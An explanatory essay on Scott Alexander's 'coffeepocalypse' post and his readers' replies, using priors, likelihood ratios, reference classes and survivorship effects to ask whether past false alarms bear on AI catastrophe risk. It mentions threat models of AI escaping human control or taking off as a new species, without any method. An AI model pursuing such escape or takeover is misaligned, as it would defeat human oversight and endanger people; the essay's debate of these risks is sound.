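# The coffeepocalypse argument as a plea for humility, and Scott Alexander's reply

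## What is the coffeepocalypse argument, and how did Scott Alexander attack it?

The coffeepocalypse argument is a common reply to people who worry that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do catastrophic harm. According to the argument, people were wrong to fear coffee, so they are wrong to fear AI too. Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and essayist, named it in an April 2024 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He called it one of the most common arguments against AI safety and said he could not see how anyone found it convincing. An audio version, Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024), came out on 3 May. Many of his readers replied that the argument was a plea for humility, and that he had mistaken it for an attempted disproof.

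Some people fear that AI will lead to job losses and widespread fake news. Others fear that systems more capable than people could escape human control and kill everyone. Alexander takes the second fear seriously. In the post, he refers to "people on my side", and in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 376* he later thanked readers for their comments on *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress that he helped write.

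### Jeffries's thread

The coffee example comes from a thread Daniel Jeffries posted on Twitter on 31 December 2023. Jeffries works in AI, the industry he was defending. His Freethink contributor page, *Daniel Jeffries*, lists him as chief executive of Kentauros AI and managing director of the AI Infrastructure Alliance, and his articles there include "Technophobia has a body count".

In the thread, Jeffries told the history of coffee as a series of fights. Rulers, clerics and brewers all opposed the drink, the rulers because they saw coffeehouses as places where revolutions start. They lost, coffee became part of daily life, and few people now remember that anyone objected. He expected AI to face a similar backlash and series of battles, then end up everywhere, with people wondering what the fuss was about. He thought the change had already begun. His stepmother was using a chatbot to help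 with her writing and find ideas for a raffle, and a friend's five-year-old daughter was making up stories with the voice version of GPT in her own language. The thread drew more than 800,000 views.

### The one-line form, two repairs and a halibut

Alexander warned readers that if they clicked through, they would find only the argument that people worried about coffee, we now know coffee is safe, and therefore AI will be safe. He had often met the same pattern before, usually with overpopulation or global cooling instead of coffee. He summarized it as the claim that somebody once worried about something and it didn't happen, so AI, which you are worried about, won't happen either. He usually answered that people have also worried about things that did happen, and asked how we know AI isn't more like those. He wrote that the people he said this to seemed surprised, as if he had betrayed them.

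He then tried to repair the argument in two ways, both of which replace the single anecdote with a claim about frequency. A *base rate* is how often something happens across a set of similar cases. If 20 of every 100 new restaurants in a city close within a year, the base rate of closure is 20 per cent. The *reference class* is the set of cases being counted. The owner of a new pizzeria can compare it with all restaurants or only with pizzerias, and may get a different base rate from each.

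The first repair Alexander considered was to read the argument as "most technologies don't go wrong". He dropped it because people make the same argument with things that are not technologies, such as overpopulation. That is a good reason to doubt that the people he had met were relying on a rule about technology, but it is a weaker objection to the rule itself. Someone who spoke only of technologies, and had counted how many went wrong, would have a real argument, though Alexander could still ask to see the count.

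The second way to repair the argument was to say that prophecies of doom have a terrible record because the world is never destroyed. Alexander objected that the forecasts of overpopulation and global cooling predicted mass death, not the end of the world, and that prophecies of mass death have sometimes come true, as with the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. He added that this repair doesn't explain the coffee example, since nobody expected coffee to kill millions. His list of fulfilled prophecies is open to challenge. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten described an acquaintance who makes a similar argument about experts and long-range forecasts, and who would answer that nobody predicted any of the three far enough ahead to count.

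After rejecting both repairs, Alexander parodied the bare form of the argument. He once heard of a dumb person who thought halibut weren't a kind of fish, and that person was wrong, therefore AI is also a kind of fish. Nobody would accept this, so what makes the coffee version any better?

The parody works because halibut and AI are unrelated. An error about one thing is evidence about another only if some premise connects the two, and the one-line form has no such premise. One reader at Astral Codex Ten supplied one by changing the example. If a man thinks halibut are cows because he tends to see cows everywhere, his mistake about halibut is a reason to doubt him when he says that AI is a cow. The same habit of error lies behind both claims. Anyone defending the coffee argument this way would have to show that the people who worry about AI have such a habit.

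### Rutherford, Szilard and the existence proof

When other people's stupidity baffles Alexander, he checks, as a rule, whether he is stupid in the same way somewhere else. This time he thought of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who argues that AI is dangerous. Russell likes to tell how the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions, in which each atom that splits sets off the next, impossible, and how Leo Szilard worked out how one could happen less than twenty-four hours later. Russell's point was that confident experts can be wrong about what is possible, so nobody should be too sure that superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, cannot exist. Alexander found the story a helpful warning when he first came across it.

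Alexander now saw the coffee argument in the nuclear story, a favourite of his own side, the people who fear AI. His hostile paraphrase of it began "There is at least one thing that was possible" and concluded that superintelligent AI is possible too. A kinder paraphrase, that people were wrong about nuclear reactions and so might be wrong about AI, did not seem much better to him. It is to his credit that he put this in the post, because if the coffee story is worthless, his own side loses the nuclear story too.

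Some of Alexander's readers thought he had conceded too much. One wrote on Astral Codex Ten that Russell's story about Rutherford comes from a much smaller reference class than the coffee story, which is one pick from an enormous number of past worries. Russell's story is about the first time people invented a plausibly catastrophic technology, and an expert had confidently called it impossible. Another reader had often told the Rutherford story to people who said human-level AI must be far off because experts said so. It is a fair reply to them, because they are relying on expert judgment, and one spectacular failure bears directly on how reliable that judgment is.

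Alexander first tried reading both stories as existence proofs, which in mathematics show that there is at least one thing of a certain kind. On this reading, Russell's story shows only that people have said "impossible" and been wrong at least once, so the listener should admit that superintelligence might be possible. The coffee story would likewise show that at least one alarm came to nothing, so the alarm about superintelligence might too.

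The first of Alexander's two objections was that one case shouldn't prove anything, even weakly. If you doubt that you will win the lottery, meeting a winner shouldn't change your mind. Suppose ten million people buy tickets and one of them wins. The winner shows that winning is possible, but you can still put your own chance at one in ten million, and you don't need to be any humbler about that estimate.

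His other objection was that an existence proof can refute only someone who claims absolute certainty. Few people on either side claim that, and he thought it uncharitable to suspect an opponent of it.

Two more terms make the objections exact. A *prior* is the probability that you give to a claim before you weigh the evidence specific to it: a doctor who knows that 1 per cent of her patients have a certain disease starts from 1 per cent with the next patient who walks in. A *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a test comes back positive for 90 per cent of the sick and 9 per cent of the healthy, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 10. To combine the two, the doctor writes her prior as odds and multiplies:

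$$\frac{1}{99} \times 10 = \frac{10}{99}$$

Odds of 10 to 99 are a probability of about 9 per cent. The test has raised her estimate a lot, though the patient is still probably healthy.

Whether AI is dangerous or safe, we would expect that somebody, at some time, worried about something harmless. As evidence about AI risk, that bare fact has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it barely changes the prior. The same goes for the bare fact that some expert once wrongly called something impossible.

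Someone who is absolutely certain, with a prior of exactly zero, stays at zero whatever the likelihood ratio, because any multiple of zero is zero. The existence proof therefore cannot change his estimate as evidence about AI, but it can persuade him that he should not have started at zero. This is the small effect that Alexander allows.

Alexander suspected that this reading might reflect an older disagreement about what to do when nobody knows the odds. Some people treat any uncertainty as a reason to assume that all will be well, a mistake he calls the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. Others hold that even a 1 per cent chance of disaster, multiplied by the size of the disaster, should leave us very concerned. He conceded that this reasoning goes wrong at very small probabilities, in ways that nobody has a good theory for. He also admitted using existence proofs himself, to show that a line of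 argument can fail and so push people towards a more sophisticated one.

Alexander then considered two more readings of the argument. The coffee story might be meant to trigger a heuristic by reminding listeners of other panics that came to nothing, and he responded by asking how often panics come to nothing. Or it might be one piece of evidence in a larger case, as "Russia has good tanks" might be in a forecast about the war in Ukraine. Neither reading satisfied him. He headed his conclusion "I Genuinely Don't Know What These People Are Thinking". His best suggestion was that his own side sometimes argues in a similar way without his noticing, and he asked readers to tell him if they caught him doing it.

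### How well the summary fits the thread

Alexander's bafflement may come partly from the summary he started with, which has Jeffries reasoning from "coffee was safe" to "AI will be safe", when most of the thread goes from "coffee won" to "AI will win". A commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed this out, noting that the thread has only a "brief dismissive mention" of doomer predictions, near the end, and that Jeffries had in mind the familiar backlash about jobs and the like. Others agreed, and one added that "doomer" rarely means somebody who expects the literal end of the world to people outside the debate. Another doubted that the coffee story was an argument at all. He took Jeffries to be saying that AI will be fine and will later seem as normal as coffee does now.

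The objection is largely right about Jeffries's thread. Alexander's halibut parody doesn't refute a forecast of social acceptance, because a long record of products that caught on despite resistance is at least relevant to whether the next one will. But Alexander was attacking a pattern he had met long before Jeffries wrote about coffee, and Jeffries did dismiss the predictions of doom in passing. Evidence that people came to accept earlier products isn't enough to justify that dismissal.

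People can easily accept a product that harms them. A reader on Astral Codex Ten gave the example of cigarettes, which were an ordinary part of American life for decades while killing, by the usual estimates, about 300,000 people a year. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail*, whose thesis is close to Jeffries's, discusses de Strata, a monk and scribe who railed against the printing press. Every new mass medium has provoked complaints like his, which have mostly failed to stop it from spreading. De Strata's side lost too, but he was right to fear for his livelihood, because printers did take over the copying of books.

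Alexander's one line also leaves out power. Jeffries's rulers and brewers had something to lose, and one commenter on Astral Codex Ten rebuilt the argument around that. In this version, it is absurd to fear coffee, and people who claimed to fear it were really protecting their power. It is also absurd to fear AI, so the people who claim to fear it are probably after power as well. The commenter thought this was a bad argument too. It assumes that the fear of AI is absurd, which is the point in dispute. A hidden motive is a reason to give less weight to somebody's word, but it has no bearing on whether the thing he warns about is harmful.

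Coffee is also a doubtful example of a needless fear. In a footnote on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that the fears about coffee "weren't even dumb", and credited people on Twitter with noticing that the rulers feared revolution and that revolution came. Organising in coffeehouses contributed to the Glorious Revolution of 1688, in which James II lost the English throne, and later to the French Revolution.

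Alexander may have overstated the role of coffeehouses. A reader of Astral Codex Ten replied that the danger came from people gathering and had little to do with coffee. Roman emperors had banned even firefighting clubs because they feared what the members might do. The reader thought coffeehouses may have been no more dangerous than taverns, in which case the revolutionaries would have met somewhere else. Or they may have created bonds between customers that taverns did not, in which case harsher regulation could have prevented the effect. The rulers were right about coffeehouses only if the second explanation is true, even though the revolutions came.

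## What does the argument claim if it only asks for humility?

Many of the readers who replied to Alexander thought he had got the argument's conclusion wrong. They said that people who bring up coffee don't mean that AI must be harmless. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten rewrote the last line as "Therefore you should be less confident", explaining that plenty of people have felt certain that something terrible was coming and most of them were wrong. On this *humility reading*, past false alarms don't disprove AI risk, but they give a reason to start from a lower estimate of it or to trust alarm less. A *false alarm* is a warning of harm that would not have come even if nobody had acted on the warning.

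A plea for humility can ask people to start with a lower probability of disaster, which changes the prior, or to trust alarm less, which changes the likelihood ratio. A person who worries about AI may have a good answer to one request but not the other. Alexander's post anticipates the general idea, but his readers defended at least five separate claims, sometimes several in one comment.

### A lower starting point

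In the plainest version of the argument, nearly every new technology has drawn dire warnings, for example that trains would kill anyone who travelled above a certain speed or that video games would corrupt the young. Nearly all of these warnings were mostly or completely wrong, so when somebody says that AI could kill everyone, our starting assumption should be "almost certainly not". The commenter who put it this way added that this is only an assumption to hold before looking at the evidence about AI, and that nobody should use it to ignore that evidence.

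Another reader compared the warnings with cancer scares. He had heard over the years that chocolate, red meat, saccharin and a red food dye cause cancer, and he thought most of these claims were nonsense. With that history, it makes sense not to change your diet whenever the local news reports a study of fourteen mice. But smoking, asbestos and repeated sunburn do cause cancer, and somebody has to look at the evidence to find out which claims are true, because the general record of cancer scares doesn't show that.

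The probability you start with can still decide your conclusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the evidence specific to AI is 20 times more probable if AI is dangerous than if it is safe. That evidence would raise a 1 per cent probability of danger to about 17 per cent, but a 0.1 per cent probability to only about 2 per cent. One commenter suggested starting at 0.001 per cent, which the same evidence would raise to only 0.02 per cent.

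But the people who worry about AI may already have started with a low probability of disaster. One reader pointed out that they probably wouldn't give a high probability to a new thing picked at random, and another noted that they tend to be enthusiastic about most other technology. If they started at 1 per cent and the evidence raised their estimate, telling them to start at 1 per cent gives them no reason to lower it. The advice matters only for people who started too high or never asked themselves where they were starting.

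The commenter who proposed the low prior also considered a bolder claim, that the burden of proof lies with whoever predicts calamity, but decided against it. Asked why, the commenter said that a burden of proof would mean at least the British civil court standard of "more likely than not", and that life should not go on as normal if there were a 49 per cent chance that the warnings were right. The questioner replied that proof of a 5 per cent chance would justify serious effort, but had so far seen a lot of conjecture and almost no proof. By this point they were arguing about what to do, which depends on how bad a mistake would be as well as how likely it is, so someone can accept the low prior and still want precautions.

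### An alarm that goes off for coffee

Other readers took the coffee story to be about how people react to new things, whatever those things are like. One reader imagined two doctors who put AI into a "doom-ometer" and get a frightening reading, until one of them remembers that a cup of coffee got a frightening reading too. The machine stands for human alarm, which on this view is like a cancer test that comes back positive for every patient, so that a sensible patient ignores the result.

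This reading explains why anyone would choose coffee as the example. The more harmless the thing people feared, the better it shows that people are easily alarmed. Overpopulation would be a worse example, because a listener might think that fear was reasonable at the time.

Another example with invented numbers shows how much it should matter that people panic easily. In this example, 100 of 10,000 new things are dangerous, and people raise the alarm about 90 of those 100. The table shows what happens as people become more nervous about the 9,900 harmless ones.

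| Share of harmless things that cause alarm | False alarms | Chance of danger if there is alarm | Chance of danger if there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 495 | about 15% | about 0.1% |
| 60% | 5,940 | about 1.5% | about 0.25% |
| 90% | 8,910 | 1% | 1% |

In the top row, 90 of the 585 alarms, or 15 per cent, are real. The likelihood ratio is 90 per cent divided by 5 per cent, or 18. It is 1.5 in the middle row and 1 in the bottom row, where an alarm does not change the probability that the danger is real.

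Suppose a woman hears that people are alarmed about AI. She believes that harmless things seldom cause alarm, so she raises her estimate of the chance that AI is dangerous from 1 per cent to 15 per cent. Then she reads about past panics over coffee and video games, decides that harmless things cause alarm about 60 per cent of the time, and lowers her estimate to 1.5 per cent. This removes most of the increase that the alarm had caused. More examples of false alarms can bring her estimate back to 1 per cent but not below it, as long as alarm is at least as common in dangerous cases as in harmless ones.

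One reader thought that a prediction of AI doom should lower her estimate of the risk. She argued that people are bad at prediction, since what they predict usually doesn't happen, and when something big does happen, usually nobody predicted it. Such a drop is mathematically possible. If people raised the alarm in 20 per cent of dangerous cases and 60 per cent of harmless ones, hearing it would cut her estimate to about 0.3 per cent.

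But both of the reader's complaints can be true without people being that perverse. If people in the top row noticed only 40 of the 100 dangers, most disasters would come without warning, and most warnings, 495 out of 535, would be false. Yet the chance of danger, 1 per cent overall, would still be more than 7 per cent when people were alarmed. Because real dangers are rare, an alarm can be wrong most of the time and still be worth hearing.

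When an alarm comes with a probability, a different correction is possible. One commenter imagined that Alexander had predicted a crash in the price of Bitcoin fifty times, with 90 per cent confidence each time, and had been right in only 10 per cent of cases. The next time he says 90 per cent, it should be read as 10 per cent. This is sound advice about one person who keeps making the same kind of forecast, but in the case of AI the earlier forecasts came from other people and concerned other things. The commenter granted that this difference weakens the argument but thought it only a matter of degree.

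Alexander anticipates this kind of correction in his post. He points out that if you can suppose a bias towards worrying too much, you can also suppose one towards ignoring problems that are frightening or expensive to fix. You would need to know which bias is at work before adjusting anything.

Distrust of alarm is easier to defend when people apply it to their own feelings. A reader compared the coffee story to an exercise from cognitive therapy. A depressed patient feels certain that a walk will make things worse, and the therapist asks about other times when something felt just as certain and turned out to be false. The therapist is trying to stop the patient from treating the feeling as evidence, not to prove that the walk will help. Someone who has merely picked up unease about AI from the news may have reason to question it in the same way.

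### Worried experts

One commenter wrote, "It's a social argument!" On this reading, the coffee story is a reply to "important people say AI is dangerous, so it is", rather than to "AI is dangerous" itself. When a newspaper reports that a respected scientist is worried, a reader who can't judge the technical case can rely only on the scientist's word, so the record of such people matters a great deal. The story about Rutherford similarly casts doubt on experts who say that something can't be done.

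The commenter described someone who starts out thinking that any given thing is unlikely to be disastrous. When you learn that authoritative people are worried, you raise your estimate of the risk a lot. Then you learn that authoritative people have worried about all sorts of harmless things, so you undo most of the increase. A reminder that authorities are often right now makes little difference, because you assumed that when you first listened to them.

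That is a good answer to Alexander's usual reply, that some worries did come true. The table already assumes that the people raising the alarm notice 90 per cent of real dangers. His post also lists dangers that people worried about too little, such as tobacco and leaded petrol, and these make alarm less informative. If people notice only 60 per cent of dangers, the chance of danger after an alarm in the top row falls from 15 to 11 per cent. The chance of danger when nobody is worried rises from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent, so a lack of worry is less reassuring. The neglected dangers also count against the low starting estimate of danger, since each is one more new thing that did go wrong.

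The estimate also depends on whether the experts reached their views separately. If two of them raise the alarm independently, each with a likelihood ratio of 18, the estimate rises from 1 per cent to about 77 per cent. If the second is only repeating the first, it stays at 15 per cent. One reader feared that people who worry about AI were repeating one another in this way, with some trusting Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of AI catastrophe, because he is clever about something else, and others then trusting them. Another reader had seen something similar in a company's research department. The managers and about half the researchers couldn't evaluate technical ideas, so they relied on magazine covers and keynote speeches. The managers then heard half of their own staff repeating what the industry was excited about, and put money into it.

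Coffee is an odd example to use against experts. One commenter observed that Jeffries blames kings, queens and sellers of alcohol, who had no special knowledge of what coffee does. Another suggested saying "elites" instead of "experts", but that only makes the claim vaguer. The rate of false alarms among monarchs is weak evidence about the rate among computer scientists, especially those warning about their own work.

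Distrust of alarm and distrust of experts don't affect the estimate of a person who worries for technical reasons. Suppose those reasons justify a likelihood ratio of 20. They raise the estimate from 1 per cent to 17 per cent whether the public panics over 5 per cent of harmless things or 60 per cent, because the calculation doesn't use the public's panic. Only a lower prior would change the answer. The commenter who called the coffeepocalypse argument a social argument recommended that people who have such reasons give them and say that they aren't relying on anyone's authority.

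A newcomer to the blog told Alexander much the same thing, writing that most people fear AI because it is new but Alexander doesn't, so the argument wasn't aimed at him. Another reader said it might suit someone who has just seen her first video about how AI will kill us all. If you tell her that people say that sort of thing all the time, she may go back to having no strong view, which is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about the subject.

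### Arguments too long to check

Technical reasons help only if you can tell good ones from bad. A fourth group of readers doubted that they could, and one of them replied to Alexander with a passage from his own *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), a lightly edited version of his LiveJournal post of January 2013. Psychologists say that people or animals have *learned helplessness* when repeated failure has taught them to stop trying. Alexander applies the idea to evaluating arguments.

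*Epistemic Learned Helplessness* opens with a friend who complains that people lack the skill of believing arguments, meaning that they hear a valid argument and still reject its conclusion. Alexander agreed at first, but a few hours later decided that such a skill would be a terrible idea. As a young man he had read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and found him obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other crackpots, who were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky but contradicted one another. One traced the story of Noah's Flood to the loss of Atlantis, another to a shift in the Earth's orbit. Since all the theories seemed practically proven and most had to be false, he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to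 believe the professors of archaeology.

He justifies this by arguing that if false arguments sound as convincing to you as true ones, being convinced by an argument has a likelihood ratio of 1, so you should keep your prior. This is the same case as the bottom row of the table, with being convinced in place of alarm.

The commenter who quoted the essay applied it to AI. Two clever people each present a long chain of reasoning, with opposite conclusions, and you know one of them has made a mistake but can't find it. A vast number of people have predicted the end of the world, and the world is still here, so you bet that the mistake is in the argument with the stranger conclusion. The commenter wrote that the coffeepocalypse argument is this reasoning shortened to a sentence or two. Another reader traced the instinct to school mathematics, where teachers tell children to check whether an answer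 looks sane and to look for a mistake if it doesn't.

This reading may be the best account of what many people mean by the coffee story, because it describes someone who has heard the case for AI risk, cannot refute it, and still isn't persuaded. That position is also reasonable, because nobody has time to become an expert on every alarming theory, and if you had to accept whatever you couldn't refute, the best debater you met would decide what you believe.

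Alexander names some of the policy's limits. He follows it mainly for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reason in most other cases. He thinks most people should use it far more widely, but he is glad that some people don't, since only they can discover that something everybody believes is wrong. He also notes that what sounds weird depends on where you grew up. In some circles, it is weird to say that astrology doesn't work.

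The essay is also hard to use against worry about AI, because Alexander responded to Velikovsky by deferring to the archaeologists rather than relying on his own sense of what was plausible. If you treat AI the same way, you have to ask what the relevant experts think, and if many of them are worried, that is a reason to worry. To be reassured, you have to distrust the experts as well as the arguments. You then have only your prior, and you need some other reason for it to be low. The commenter's reason was the many failed prophecies of the end of the world, which is the first version of the humility reading again.

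Another reader claimed to know something about where the mistake lies. Suppose your election model predicts that Donald Trump will win, and I point out that it also predicted he would win in 2020, when he lost. I'm claiming that your model is faulty, not that he never wins, and I can claim this without finding the fault. In the same way, if people once had a seemingly airtight argument that nuclear weapons would destroy us, and we are still here, then a similar argument about AI probably has a hidden flaw. The weak point is the word "similar", because an election model is the same model each time you run it, but the arguments about nuclear weapons and AI are different. As someone replied, if two arguments count as similar just because both end in doom, no argument for doom could persuade you, however good it was.

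### Doubt about every forecast

The last and most general version says that people can't predict large changes far ahead, whether good or bad. According to one commenter, Alexander's examples of disasters that nobody worried about support this claim, because they are also failures of prediction. Only a long run of accurate forecasts would count against it, since a few could be right by chance.

People who hold this view have to give up comforting forecasts as well as frightening ones. Jeffries's thread is itself a forecast, and if nobody can foresee the effects of a new technology, he can't either. Another commenter had saved a news item from April 2004 in his calendar to check later. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology predicted in it that home nanofactories, machines that build things molecule by molecule, would arrive "almost certainly within 20 years". It said they would solve many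 of the world's problems but also start the greatest arms race in history. The twenty years ended in the month of Alexander's post, and neither the abundance nor the arms race had arrived.

Doubt of this kind makes an estimate less certain without lowering it. One reader wrote that any answer except "I don't know" was hubris, and another replied that someone with no information should say 50 per cent. A third thought it would be mad to act on that, since a 50 per cent chance of doom would justify spending almost everything on prevention, and proposed starting at 0.001 per cent. But if ignorance justified giving "AI will destroy the world" a probability of 0.001 per cent, it would equally justify giving "AI will not destroy the world" the same probability, and the two have to add up to 100 per cent. A low estimate has to come from knowing something, such as how earlier warnings turned out.

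The commenter who had rewritten Alexander's last line ended up close to this position. He thought that past panics leave us with no idea how likely an AI catastrophe is, and that people who say so usually add that they won't spend much on prevention until somebody gives them a good reason. Their reluctance to spend doesn't follow from not knowing the likelihood. A person with no idea whether a bridge will hold could just as well refuse to cross until somebody has inspected it.

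## Can a record of past panics tell us how likely the next warning is to be true?

Most forms of the humility reading, from the low prior to the distrust of worried experts, depend on the historical claim that people have raised the alarm many times and were usually wrong. Alexander's main reply is that nobody has shown this. A listener reminded of other panics by the coffee story could just as well think of times when people worried too little until things were already out of control. Besides tobacco and leaded petrol, Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten gives as examples global warming, the painkiller OxyContin, al-Qaeda and the growing tension in Europe before the First World War.

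Alexander therefore argues that anyone who offers past panics as a reason for calm must first show that such panics are more common than "ostrich-head-burying", his name for ignoring a real danger. He applies the same standard to his own side. Rutherford's mistake about chain reactions is a reason to distrust claims of impossibility only if such claims are wrong more often than they are right, and some have held up very well, such as the claim that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine.

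Alexander doubts that anyone can meet this demand. He places the task somewhere between "nobody has done it" and "impossible in principle", and admits that insisting on it would eliminate "90%+ of discourse".

### Is the demand too strict?

Alexander had already argued in *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019), on his previous blog, Slate Star Codex, that you can suppose a bias in either direction. For example, supporters of a plan to colonise the moon may have watched too much science fiction, or may be listening to aerospace companies that want the contracts. Its opponents may be Luddites, or may have an inborn preference for forests and grassland. People also tend to notice only the biases that work against them. When experimenters showed partisans a video about Israel and Palestine that was meant to be neutral, each side thought it favoured the other.

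The rules Alexander proposed in 2019 are milder than his demand in 2024. He thought it fair to bring up a bias if you can put a number on it, if it is news to the listener, or if there is a less biased source to turn to. "The company that makes this drug paid for the study" may be news to the listener, while "You are a straight man" is not. By these rules, a list of past panics could be useful to someone who had assumed that panics in newspapers were rare, even if nobody had counted them.

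The milder rules seem better, because people often reason well from frequencies they haven't counted. A woman whose brother has announced six business ideas, all of which came to nothing, can reasonably doubt the seventh without a survey. She can trust her impression because she has seen all six ideas and they came from the same man. The coffee argument has neither advantage, since nobody has seen more than a small part of the record and the warnings came from thousands of unrelated people.

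Alexander also asks for a slightly wrong comparison, between false warnings and dangers that nobody warned about. To judge how likely a warning is to be true, we need to compare false warnings with true ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people issue 100 warnings, of which 20 are true and 80 false, and that another 200 dangers arrive without a warning. The next warning has only a 20 per cent chance of being true, even though dangers without a warning far outnumber false warnings, because those 200 dangers affect only how often harm occurs.

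Some neglected dangers do belong in that comparison, because somebody warned of them and was ignored. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, describe a 2001 European Environment Agency volume of cases, all of which had early warnings but no preventive action. These warnings were true, so filing them under "things people didn't worry about" makes the record of warnings look less accurate than it is.

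### Good tanks and picked examples

Even a true story from the record may be no evidence about the next warning, depending on how the speaker found it. Alexander gives the example of someone who argues that Russia will win the war in Ukraine because it has good tanks. Suppose a hundred aspects of war matter as much as tanks. In a fairly even contest, each side will be better at some of them. If the speaker went looking for points in Russia's favour, he has shown only that Russia is ahead on at least one, which you could have guessed. If he came across the fact by chance, it is slight evidence that Russia will win.

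Suppose Russia leads on 60 of the hundred aspects if it is going to win and on 40 if it is going to lose. An aspect drawn at random is 1.5 times as likely to favour Russia if it is going to win as if it is going to lose. An advocate who can search all hundred will find one that favours Russia in either case, so his example has a likelihood ratio of 1.

People who bring up coffee are in the advocate's position, because they chose an example that had turned out well. But even a false alarm chosen at random would barely change the estimate of someone who already knew the record. If 20 of the 100 warnings she knows about came true, one more false alarm makes it 20 in 101 and lowers her estimate from 20 per cent to 19.8. If someone remembered only four warnings, two of them true, his estimate would fall from 50 per cent to 40. Alexander adds that we have so much other evidence about what is dangerous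 that one randomly chosen example would hardly matter.

The same objection applies to Alexander's own list. He chose tobacco and OxyContin because they turned out badly, so they show only that complacency is sometimes a mistake, which his opponents could also have guessed.

### Which cases belong in the record?

Even with a complete and honest list of past panics, we would still have to choose a reference class. The broadest class, every warning anyone has ever given, probably favours calm, but nobody has that list, and most of the warnings on it concern small harms. New technologies are a closer match to AI and also favour calm, since most of them have caused nothing like the disasters people predicted. But this class leaves out wars and epidemics, which have caused mass death.

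One commenter on Astral Codex Ten preferred to sort warnings by motive, on the rule that threats mostly don't materialise when the people who describe them stand to gain from being believed. He had in mind the salesman in Herman Melville's story "The Lightning-Rod Man", who frightens a householder and then offers to sell him protection. The rule is useful, but to apply it to AI you first have to settle whether the people giving the warnings would gain from them.

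Another commenter thought that the usual panics came from people who knew little about the subject, unlike Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, leading AI researchers who have warned of disaster. The commenter saw a closer match in the Manhattan Project scientists who feared that the nuclear bomb might lead to human extinction. Warnings from a technology's own builders give more reason to worry, because these people know the subject and are criticising their own work. But there are very few such warnings, and the main one is still unresolved, because nuclear weapons have not destroyed humanity but still could.

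Earlier warnings about AI look like the most relevant class. If researchers had repeatedly named a date for catastrophe and the date had passed, their next warning would deserve less trust. Few of the usual examples fit that description. OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared misuse such as disinformation, and did not predict that the model would kill anyone. In 2023 Hinton expected AI smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast a failure before 2043. People also count calls for regulation as failed predictions, though you can want a safety rule for something you expect to be harmless. Sceptics do have a fair complaint about warnings with no date, because a warning can never be shown to be false if the disaster can always be put off by another few years.

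The most alarming class of past cases contains species rather than technologies. When a more capable species arrives, less capable ones often die out, as many large animals did after people reached new continents. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about forecasting AI, includes a sample sentence of reasoning by analogy in which the speaker is torn between seeing AI as a technology and seeing it as a new intelligent species, and leans towards the species. The analogy is loose. No species has been designed by the one it displaced, and some less capable animals, such as dogs and chickens, have multiplied because people found them useful.

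The term "outside view" originally meant setting aside the details of a case and looking at the statistics for similar ones. Kokotajlo thinks people now use it for almost anything, including a feeling that an idea is too weird, and guesses that only a fifth of uses involve a reference class. A real reference class needs a large sample of closely similar cases. An analogy can rest on a few cases that are somewhat alike, and Kokotajlo objects when people give it the credibility of the stricter method. He objects for the same reason when people notice one bias and shift their estimate by whatever amount feels right, without looking for biases that point the other way. By his standard, the coffee and extinct animal examples are both analogies.

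Somebody told Kokotajlo that because nobody has ever seen an AI takeoff, in which an AI rapidly gains far greater abilities, we can understand one only through the outside view. He thought this was backwards, because the outside view would work much better if we had already seen many takeoffs.

Philosophers have discussed the difficulty of choosing a class, known as the reference class problem, since at least Hans Reichenbach in the twentieth century. According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, the problem is milder when someone makes many predictions at once, and statistical tools can then keep it small, though they cannot solve it for an individual case. A car insurer, for example, can sort a million drivers by age or by postcode and check which better predicts the next year's accidents. Nobody can run that test on the arrival of advanced AI, which has happened at most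 once.

Some reference classes are better than others. "Things beginning with A" is a silly class for AI because the first letter has no effect on danger. The members of a good class share whatever would cause the harm, and people who disagree about AI mostly disagree about what that is. Someone who sees AI as another tool will look up the record of tools, but someone who expects it to pursue goals of its own will find that record irrelevant.

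### Extinctions that nobody lives to count

The commenter on Astral Codex Ten who bet against the stranger conclusion relied on the many failed prophecies of the end of the world. None has come true, which looks like the strongest possible record.

Our record would contain no human extinctions however great the past dangers had been. Imagine 1,000 planets, each facing a threat with a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone. On about 500 of them, people survive and see that the predicted disaster didn't happen. They would be badly mistaken to conclude from their perfect record of survival that the threat had been small. Statisticians call this an observer selection effect, because only survivors can examine the evidence.

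The effect applies only to disasters that would leave nobody to count them, so it can't excuse a failed prediction of famine or plague. Survivors can also look for near misses. Another reader pointed to signs that about 900,000 years ago the ancestors of modern humans fell from roughly 100,000 individuals to 1,000. Some prophecies fail for reasons that anyone can check. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists had good grounds for rejecting this before anyone switched the machine on, and those grounds are better evidence against his claim than our survival is.

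### What people find when they check

The collider is unusual among the standard examples because somebody did predict that it would end the world. The best-known fears about trains and electricity were much smaller, although the investor Sarah Guo has said that people once thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world. Victorian doctors wrongly suspected that the shaking and speed of trains could injure the brain and drive passengers mad. New Yorkers in 1889 rightly feared overhead electric wires, having just seen a lineman die among the wires and hang there smouldering. We can't learn much from either case about how often warnings of extinction fail.

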